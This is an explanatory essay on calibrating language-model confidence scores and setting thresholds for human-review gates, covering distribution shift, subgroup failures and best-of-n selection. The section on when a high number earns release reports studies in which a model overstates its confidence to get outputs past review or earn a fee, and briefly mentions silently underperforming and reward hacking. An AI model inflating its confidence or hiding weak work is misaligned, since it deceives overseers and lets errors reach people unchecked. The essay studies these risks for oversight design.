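The best recent models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Some questions were puzzles or calculations. Others had answers that were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who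 guesses among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, came last with 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge, so a model can score well without being able to tell when it is wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475 (lower is better), while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that differences in accuracy distort comparisons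 between models for this reason.

A review gate can miss most errors when a model's confidence scores are bunched near the top. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions with buried evidence. The model stated at least 90% confidence on 118 of 123 answers, with an average of 98%, and was right on 81% of those. An exception-review gate set at 90% would have sent five answers to people, four of them wrong, and released the other 22 errors unread. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident on the same kind of question. Both companies have since released newer models.

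According to the AI news site ActuIA, a preprint found that older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, were more overconfident on harder tasks. If the same is true of other models, a system's own quality estimate is least reliable on the outputs that most need a reviewer.

Expressions of confidence inside a model's reasoning can also change its decisions. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted confident or doubtful wording into partly finished reasoning, then let the model either answer or delegate. Across 18 experiments with open models, the wording changed how often they delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether the wording changed the decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether the model could solve that problem alone.

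### Better answers and better signals

A developer can train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, instead of adding a gate. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on three open models and three sets of factual questions. To make the comparison fair, they set each gate's threshold so that the gated model answered the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model.

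Abstention training improved the answers more than it improved the choice of when to abstain. When the gate scored answers by average token likelihood, 59% of the answers it held back were wrong. When it used semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, about the same as for TruthRL (84%), the strongest of the abstention-trained methods. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training also taught it to answer more questions correctly.

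Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then added a gate that uses a probe to decide which answers to accept. Their models had an average error rate of 26.0% among accepted answers, against 27.4% for TruthRL at the same coverage. They could also change how many questions the system answered by moving the gate's threshold, without retraining. But about a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong, so the choice between the two methods matters less than how poorly small models answer factual questions from memory.

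A model can also learn to predict, before it answers, whether it will succeed. Yang and colleagues compared this trained self-assessment with other signals for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. Trained self-assessment scored 0.80, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, perhaps because averaging can obscure a single doubtful token. Training self-assessment by fine-tuning models on the correct decisions left them, on average, with about a third of their original mathematical performance, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it.

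Confidence signals can work well on narrow tasks with plenty of labelled examples. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained four models to label phrases in chest X-ray reports, such as "lungs" or "possible edema". They used 256 of the 511 labelled sentences in their test set to set a confidence threshold for each type of phrase. Their gate accepted a sentence if at least 95% of its labelled phrases met their thresholds, and they tested it on the remaining 255 sentences. (The paper calls these sentences reports.)

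The gate in Shetty and colleagues' procedure accepted 140 of 255 items without manual review. The accepted items' average match with the experts' labels was 0.919 out of 1, compared with 0.772 for the items sent to people. If the gate had accepted everything, the average would have been about 0.85. At two minutes per item, the gate would save 280 of 510 minutes of expert time. The models never became reliable enough on phrases that express uncertainty, so the procedure sends any item with such a phrase to a person.

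### Why training can produce overconfidence

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right might therefore gain a point by guessing, and it risks nothing. If developers use the same scoring in training, they teach the model to answer whenever it can produce something plausible. The accuracy training that Zhang and colleagues used also scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, at −1.

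Changing the reward for abstention should help models decide when to answer, but in one study it usually had little effect on how often they answered. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the expected score for answering with probability p of being right is 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%. Raising the reward for abstention to 0.5 moves this threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25%. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with each of these three abstention rewards, the share of questions it answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

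Training a model to be more accurate can also make the signals that a gate uses less reliable. The training improved accuracy in every setting that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it often made likelihood, self-verification and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that the researchers refitted after training was less affected.

Preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers, can also push models toward overconfidence. If people favour answers that sound sure, the reward model learns to score them higher, but the comparisons don't record how often those answers are right. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found both this preference and worse calibration after such training. The effect isn't inevitable, though. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being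 Tested?* (2025) describes it as dependent on the data and the training objective, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench.

### Shared blind spots

A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 are misconceptions. A judge from the same model family catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, so it misses 42 errors. If a second judge with the same overall miss rate missed errors independently of the first, the two together would miss about 18. If it shared the first judge's misconceptions, they would miss about 37, nearly all of them misconceptions.

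A developer could easily overlook this, because agreement between two judges, or among repeated answers, looks more trustworthy than a single judgment or answer. The May self-verification results fit this pattern, as does the finding in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that repeated sampling can reproduce a shared error with high confidence.

Asking a model the same question several times can still be worth the extra computation. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices. Nothing in a single answer distinguished the model's confident errors from its confident correct answers, but the level of agreement across several answers gave some warning.

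A judge from a different developer may help, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen model to grade answers during training and an OpenAI model to grade the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the first judge's weaknesses would not automatically score well with the second.

### When a high number earns release

So far, the errors in confidence have been side effects of training. An exception-review gate can add a direct incentive to overstate, because a high number lets an output skip review. Lovén and colleagues analyse a system that loses points for inaccurate confidence and gains them when its work goes ahead without human approval. If the true chance of success is p and the system states r, its expected payoff is, apart from a constant,

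−c(r − p)² + b if the gate releases the output, and −c(r − p)² if it doesn't

Here c is the weight on accurate confidence and b is the reward for release. If p is below the gate's threshold t, an honest statement earns 0, while stating t earns b − c(t − p)². Overstating therefore earns more than honesty whenever b is greater than c(t − p)².

With a threshold of 90% and c set to 1, even a reward of 0.04 makes it worthwhile to state 90% for every output whose true chance is between 70% and 90%. Outputs with a 71% chance and an 89% chance then get the same number, and no relabelling can separate them. A developer who knew the size of the reward could compensate by raising the threshold, for example to 90% in order to release only outputs with a true chance of at least 70%. But releasing only outputs with a true chance of at least 90% would require a threshold of 110%, which is impossible.

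The trilemma in the paper's title is that a system can't always choose the most useful action while also stating its confidence honestly and avoiding human approval, if some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold. This is nearly true by definition, since the gate exists to hold back such actions. The inequality is more informative, but it applies only if something rewards release. Without that reward, stating confidence honestly is the best policy in this model.

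Lovén and colleagues tested the argument without training a model. They had Qwen2.5-7B write up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks, with average token likelihood as the confidence. A program with access to the correct answers then chose the model's answer with the highest payoff for each task. With no reward for release, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score. With the largest reward, the score was 41% worse than with no reward. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 70%, about 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when there was no choice of answers. Two other models gave similar results.

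Some inflation was inevitable because the rule for choosing answers rewarded release. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic works on real outputs, but it does not show whether a model would learn to overstate its confidence during training.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a language model the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told it the true chance of success, so no overstatement could be an honest mistake. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When the model had to estimate its own chances on real tasks, the incentive also made its reports less accurate and less informative. This is good evidence that a model can respond to an incentive it knows about, but an ordinary gate may offer no such fee, and the model may not know that the gate exists.

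A system could also mislead by leaving something out, for example by doing worse work than it is capable of without saying so.

Checking results can reveal overstatement, but it takes many results. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 outputs with known outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it. Detecting an overstatement of 5 points takes about 2,400. Outputs that go out unread count only if someone later finds out whether they were right.

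Lovén and colleagues also propose taking the score from a separate critic that is rewarded only for accurate confidence, not for getting outputs through the gate, so it has no incentive to overstate. But their proof assumes that the critic can estimate the true chance of success as well as the answering model can, and a critic built from a similar model may miss the same errors.

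## What happens to the threshold when the inputs change?

A developer sets a threshold using labelled outputs, and its guarantee holds only while new outputs resemble those. Researchers call a difference between the labelled and new outputs a distribution shift, which has three main kinds. A system may receive new kinds of input, as when a model trained on company filings is given tweets. The base rate of errors may rise, perhaps because customers start asking harder questions. Or the relation between inputs and correct answers may change. If a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same questions and a chatbot gives the same answers with the same confidence, but some of those answers are now wrong.

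In the earlier example of exception review, 500 of 10,000 outputs were wrong, and the gate flagged 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The table shows what happens if the share of wrong outputs rises from 5% to 15%, if the gate flags only half of the wrong outputs, or if both happen.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs the score catches | Outputs people read | Wrong outputs released | Error rate among released outputs |
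|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1,350 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,200 | 250 | 2.8% |
| 15% | 80% | 2,050 | 300 | 3.8% |
| 15% | 50% | 1,600 | 750 | 8.9% |

The reviewers' workload is a poor warning of errors in the outputs they don't read. It grows by less than a fifth between the first row and the last, while the error rate among those unread outputs rises more than sevenfold. If only the score gets worse, the workload falls.

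### New kinds of input

A model calibrated on familiar data can become less well calibrated as its inputs change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. One method they compared was temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence values with a single number chosen on ordinary pictures. On small pictures in ten categories, the gap between confidence and accuracy after temperature scaling was 0.05 for the median distortion, but at least 0.18 for the worst quarter of them. Both figures were higher without the adjustment, at 0.13 and 0.29. In a separate test on advertising clicks, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

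Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better on the distorted pictures, with gaps of 0.04 and 0.11. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Labelled examples can repair calibration, but only if they come from the new inputs.

New inputs can also weaken a score's ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones, and relabelling cannot repair that. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 1,000 sentences from company filings to find the names of people, organisations and places, then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets about any subject. A model with half a billion parameters made errors in 34.3% of the filing sentences, but in fewer than 2% of those with scores in the top 40%. On news, it made errors in 58.8% of sentences overall and in about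 15–25% of the highest-scored ones. It made errors in about 95% of the tweets, and no score could separate out a usefully large group of correct ones.

The best score also changed with the type of text. On filings, the average probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the 0.80 for an average over only the tokens of the name itself. On tweets, the whole-output score fell to 0.63 and the name-only score to 0.72. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model writes its answers in a fixed format. Brackets and labels have a probability near 1 whatever the input, so they drown out doubt about the name. A developer who chose between the two scores on filings would have picked the wrong one for tweets. (The tweets were a deliberately extreme test, and the training set was small.)

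The direction of the miscalibration can change too. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract items such as drug names and side effects from official US drug labels, and findings from chest X-ray reports. The model was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels and overconfident on the X-ray reports. Part of the difference may come from how the items were scored, since another AI model judged the drug-label items, while the X-ray items had to match doctors' annotations exactly.

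Even without a change of domain, a threshold set on the X-ray reports missed its target. Shrestha and Kim aimed for at most 10% errors among accepted items, but the error rate was 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for a second model, Llama-4-Maverick. Their procedure chose a threshold at which the error rate in the calibration sample just met the target, without the safety margin that Geifman and El-Yaniv's upper limit provides.

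That margin doesn't protect a threshold from unfamiliar inputs. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models that choose among fixed options, such as news topics. They set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, and tested them in nine changed settings with three training runs each. With the probability of the chosen option as the score, the smaller model's error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests and averaged 16.0%. With a score trained to predict errors, it exceeded 10% in 5 tests and averaged 6.4%. The larger model's error rate exceeded 10% in 5 tests with the probability score and 3 with the trained score. The trained score may have worked better because it accounted for the number of options, and a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with two.

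In some settings, even a strict threshold would have let through many wrong answers. On questions from bank customers with 77 possible intents, and on financial tweets with 20 possible topics, the most confident 5% of the smaller model's choices were wrong 30–60% of the time.

### Beyond the range of the data

The worst failures occur when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under three degrees of shift. The methods predict a number and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On new data from familiar conditions, each conformal method's intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, the 11 methods that always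 give an interval each averaged between 40% and 75%.

In one dataset, on the energy needed to heat buildings, the methods were trained on designs with windows up to a certain size and tested on designs with larger ones. Methods built on decision trees can't extrapolate a trend beyond their training data. Two of them predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre for the larger windows, the same as for the largest windows in the training data, when the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value only 2–4% of the time. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it widened the intervals only by an amount that had been enough for smaller windows.

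A gate could send predictions with wide intervals to an engineer, but it would have released these predictions because their intervals stayed narrow. Intervals from an ensemble of neural networks were also too narrow, containing the true value only 60% of the time on average across the seven datasets. They still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so they remained partly useful for ranking predictions by error, even though they were no longer calibrated.

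Better testing on the original data wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Lawal and colleagues tuned each method's settings on that data, the tuned version beat the default in 59% of cases under familiar conditions but in 49% under the hardest shift, which is no better than chance.

### Weighting the old labels

If the new inputs are the same kinds as before in different proportions, a developer can reuse the old labels by weighting them. Suppose hard questions make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the new questions. Each labelled hard question gets a weight of 5 (50% divided by 10%), and each easy one a weight of about 0.56 (50% divided by 90%). Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that conformal guarantees still hold under this kind of shift if the weights are correct. Developers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones.

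Weighting needs no new labels, only a sample of the new inputs. But it assumes that the correct answer to any given input stays the same, and that every kind of new input already appears among the old ones. It also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each labelled example. With 1,000 labels in the example above, the effective size is only 360. If hard questions rose to 90% of those in use, it would be 123.

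Weighting worked well in the engineering study when the effective size was large. Under mild shift, a weighted conformal method gave an interval for at least 99% of cases on the four datasets with effective sizes above 120. On the smallest dataset, with an effective size of 7, it abstained on 76% of cases. Errors in estimating the weights didn't cause the abstentions, since on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights, using them slightly increased abstention, from 26% to 28%.

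On the five datasets where the new inputs lay outside the old range, the weighted method abstained on 98% of cases. That is sensible, but the remaining answers weren't necessarily reliable. In a test on concrete strength, it answered only 3% of cases, and only 67% of the intervals it gave contained the true value.

### When errors become more common

A score can work exactly as before and the threshold can still fail, because the error rate among released outputs depends on the base rate:

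error rate = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of wrong outputs that the gate flags, and f is the share of right outputs that it flags. If p rises to 15%, as in the table, the gate would have to flag 94% of the wrong outputs, instead of 80%, to keep the error rate at 1.2% without flagging more of the right ones.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a similar change on school science questions. They set a threshold for a 10% error rate on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. In the test, half of the questions were hard and a sixth were easy. Over 500 random splits of the data, the error rate for Qwen3-4B exceeded 10% in 47% of the trials, and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B did so in 32%. The procedure was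 supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. (It failed in about 10% of trials even without a shift.)

Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level solved the problem for these two models, with no failures in 500 trials. If the error rate among accepted answers is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of the groups. This holds as long as the mix of questions within each group stays the same and the gate can identify each question's group.

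The test was somewhat circular, because Salem and colleagues used each model's own score to decide which questions were hard. When they repeated it using a different model's score to measure difficulty, the single threshold failed in 31–39% of trials across three models, and the separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

### Groups hidden by an average

Even when the inputs don't shift, a gate can meet its target overall and fail for one group. In the drug-label test, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's 110,664 items were correct, so a single threshold with a 5% error target accepted nearly everything. But in the sections on use in children, only 74.3% of the 1,954 items were correct, and the gate would have released about 500 wrong ones. When Shrestha and Kim set a threshold for each section, no value met the target for these items, so all of them went to human reviewers. The section thresholds also held back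 60% of the items on drug interactions.

The engineering study found similar gaps. Under mild shift, the neural-network ensemble's intervals contained the true value 91% of the time on average, but only 81% in the worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, each subgroup covered a range of the variable that had shifted, so the worst subgroup was often the one furthest from familiar conditions.

Sending more outputs to people doesn't always help the group on which a model is least accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets on which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not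 have been diagnosed yet.

On all five datasets, a stricter threshold raised the average accuracy of the accepted answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or nothing. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

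A stricter gate can make accuracy worse. Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube, and the model is right about 60 of them. The missing tube makes it confident that there is no fluid, so its wrong answers tend to have high scores. If the gate holds back the 40 lowest-scored answers, and 30 of those are right, it releases 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy among the released answers drops from 60% to 50%.

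Jones and colleagues trained models for similar accuracy in every group before adding a gate, and found that stricter thresholds then improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and developers often lack that information.

Group thresholds have the same requirement, and they also increase the number of reviews. Salem and colleagues propose a method that tries the threshold for the most specific group first and falls back on broader groups if an answer doesn't pass. To limit errors in all groups at once, it divides the permitted chance of failure among them. On the science questions, the share that Qwen3-4B could answer without review fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48% with this method. The error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% target. Much of the extra review therefore reduced errors further than the target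 required.

Every group needs its own labeled examples. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 accepted examples with no errors. A limit of 1% requires about 300. To keep 95% confidence across five groups together, the developer can split the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among them, which raises these figures to 44 and about 460 per group.

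### When the right answer changes

Inputs may look entirely familiar even when their relation to the correct answers has changed. In the engineering study, one dataset came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street, next to an accurate reference instrument. Lawal and colleagues trained the methods to convert the sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels using data collected before December 2004, then tested them on the following months. For each type of measurement, at most 1.6% of the new values were outside the old range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor's readings related to carbon monoxide levels.

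For two of the methods, the intervals contained the true level 93–97% of the time on held-out data from before December. From December to March, the monthly figures were 86–93% for one method and 69–74% for the other. The drop came with the season, so tests on the autumn data didn't show it. Weighting can't correct this kind of change, because it only adjusts how often each input appears.

A developer can cause a similar change by editing a prompt. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among its accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. The questions and correct answers were the same, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same chance of error. A new threshold brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions without review. Rewording the prompt in a formal style had almost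 no effect.

A gate can also release answers when no correct one is available. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some questions, and their full system held back only about 40% of its answers to those questions.

Online recalibration adjusts the threshold continually as the correct answers become known. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method of this kind in 2021. In a simple version with a 1% target, the threshold rises by 0.99 units after each error and falls by 0.01 units after each output that causes none. The two movements balance when one output in 100 causes an error, so the method needs no assumption about how the inputs change. With a larger unit, the threshold adapts faster but is less stable.

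This suits a weather forecast, which everyone can check the next day. In exception review, nobody checks the released outputs, so someone would have to keep labeling a sample of them. Lawal and colleagues say that how many labels are needed to recover from a sudden change is an open question.

### Alarms and new labels

Some changes can be detected without labels. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 from a changed setting. An alarm based on the distance between new inputs and familiar ones detected 97–98% of the moves to a new subject area, after about 12 questions on average. It almost never detected when some answers became much more common than others, for example when most news stories were about one topic. A test that compared how often the model chose each answer detected 95–99% of those changes, after about 36 questions, but it also gave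 a false alarm in 6–10% of unchanged streams.

These alarms detect change, which isn't the same as harm. The new mix of news topics set off the second alarm, but the models were no less accurate than on familiar questions. In the example of the shop's returns period, the questions and the chatbot's answers stay the same, so an alarm that monitors only these could not detect the problem.

Saeed and colleagues had their system switch to a stricter threshold after each alarm, with mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, the switch reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On one set of customer requests, it raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

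The more dependable response is to label some of the new data and set a new threshold. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when Llama-3.1-8B is switched from a difficult exam covering many subjects to the school science questions. With 25 new labels, fewer than the minimum of 29, no threshold could meet the 10% target. With 50 labels, the model could answer 28% of the questions without review. With 100 it could answer 56%, and with 500 it could answer 70%, about the same share as without the switch. Adding the old labels to the 500 new ones reduced that share to 42%.

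New labels don't help if the model is too inaccurate or its score is too poor. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on new types of question and used 160 further labels to set each new threshold. On the customer requests, the smaller model could then answer 45% without review, with an error rate of 4.5%. On the bank customers' questions, no threshold passed. On the financial tweets, one passed, but only about 5 of 400 answers met it, and 2 of those were wrong.

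## Why does picking the best-scored of many outputs favour the scorer's mistakes?

Choosing by a score can make the score misleading even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and a person sees only the one with the highest score, a rule researchers call best-of-n. Real quality and scoring errors can both raise a score, so the top answer is probably good but also probably overrated. The overrating grows with the number of answers. Whether the chosen answer also gets worse depends mostly on the scorer's rare, very large errors.

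### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the highest-scored option tends to be worse than its score, even if the scoring errors for each option average zero. They built on work by Harrison and March, who in 1984 called the gap between what a decision-maker expects and what happens "postdecision surprise".

Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the option with the highest score looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

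The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two lines. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. With s for score and q for true quality,

s_w − q_w ≥ s_b − q_b

The winning option, w, scores at least as high as the truly best option, b, but its quality is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its quality, is therefore at least as large as b's. The error on b averages zero because true quality alone determines which option is b. The error on w must then average zero or more, and it averages more than zero whenever errors can change which option wins.

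The gap is smaller when the options clearly differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's score is 0.54 too high on average. If they are −2, 0 and 2, the best option wins 92% of the time and the gap is 0.21. (These gaps are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05.) Errors that all the options share also do less damage, because a scorer that overrates every answer to a question by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly.

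### Disappointment and harm

A language model's outputs vary in quality, so a more realistic example lets quality vary too. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scoring error independently follows the same distribution, and the score is their sum. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 100 outputs averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

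Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a score. The winner's true quality therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its score is error.

| Number of outputs | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the truly best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
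| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Selection still helped a great deal, even though the winner's quality was lower than its score. A random output has an average quality of 0, and a perfect scorer choosing among 100 would reach 2.51, so this very noisy scorer achieved about 70% of the possible gain.

Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. Three oil engineers first described it in 1971, after noticing that companies earned poor returns on drilling rights they had won at auction. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a milder version, in which the winning bidder makes a smaller profit than expected, from a harsher one, in which the bidder loses money. Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about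 $2 on average.

A bidder who overestimates an item's value loses money by paying that estimate. A best-of-n rule picks the top-scored output whether its score is 3 or 5, so an inflated score does no damage until someone relies on the number itself. This happens at an exception-review gate, which releases an output unread if its score is above a threshold.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make a related distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that did best. The winner's result overstates how well it will do in future. The company may also suffer regret, the loss from adopting a version that isn't truly the best. In the example with 100 outputs, the score overstates the winner's quality by 1.77, while the regret is only about 0.7. Correcting the overstatement may not reduce the regret. Halving every score, for instance, would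 make the scores right on average, but the same output would win. Berman and colleagues found that adopting the top performer without any correction worked well for keeping regret low.

Halving the scores applies Smith and Winkler's remedy of combining each score with a prior estimate of how good such outputs usually are. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one output scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Their corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.6, so the second output now ranks first. The calculation requires knowing how both quality and errors are distributed, and Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where a decision-maker would get that information.

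### Which outputs win

Harm occurs when generating more candidates makes the chosen one worse. A formula that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take as their starting point shows when this can happen. Imagine ranking every answer a model might give to a question by its score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a particular one. An answer with u = 0.99 is at the edge of the top 1%. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The average quality of the winner among N candidates is

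V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

An answer at rank u wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so rank u gets weight N·u^(N−1). The winner's quality is a weighted average of quality at every rank, and as N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the top ranks.

When a system picks the best-scored of N answers, the chance that its pick comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N. That chance is 1% for a single random answer and 47% for the best of 64.

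The next table compares two imaginary scorers on a model that gets about half its answers right. With the sound scorer, an answer's chance of being right equals the share of other answers it outscores, so an answer that outscores 80% of the others is right 80% of the time. The flawed scorer is identical except that every answer in its top 1% is wrong.

| Number of candidates | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1% | Winner is right, sound scorer | Winner is right, flawed scorer |
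|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| 64 | 47% | 98% | 51% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 36% |
| 500 | 99% | 99.8% | 0.6% |

With ten candidates, the flawed scorer is still very useful. With 64, it is barely better than choosing at random, and with 500 it almost always picks a wrong answer. A flaw this severe is unlikely, but a milder one would have the same kind of effect.

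The formula contains only ranks, so relabelling the scores, which keeps their order, can't change which answers win.

More candidates can therefore lower the winner's quality only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, which is usually near rank 1 − 1/N when N candidates have already been drawn. On average, the extra candidate helps if quality is still rising with score there and does harm if quality is falling.

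Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already used this ranking approach to study how quality changes as selection gets stricter. They describe four patterns, in which quality keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking. A decline isn't inevitable, despite the name of their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", because quality may also keep rising.

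The theorem that quality changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality, is too general. Suppose that answers are right only if they score between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The best of 5 is right 43% of the time, the best of 50 only 5% of the time, and the best of 1,000 63% of the time, so quality changes direction twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove instead that the winner's quality can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can increase N until one more candidate stops helping, and no larger number will do better.

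### Rare, large errors

One possible reason for quality to fall at the very highest scores is that very large errors are too common. Gui, Shao and colleagues analyse scores that consist of true quality plus an independent error, where quality has a fixed maximum and minimum. An extremely high score then means either that a good output received a large positive error or that a bad output received a slightly larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

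For example, suppose that half of all answers are right, that right answers have a quality of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the scorer adds an error to the quality. A right answer needs an error of 5 to score 6, and a wrong answer needs an error of 6. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
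|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |

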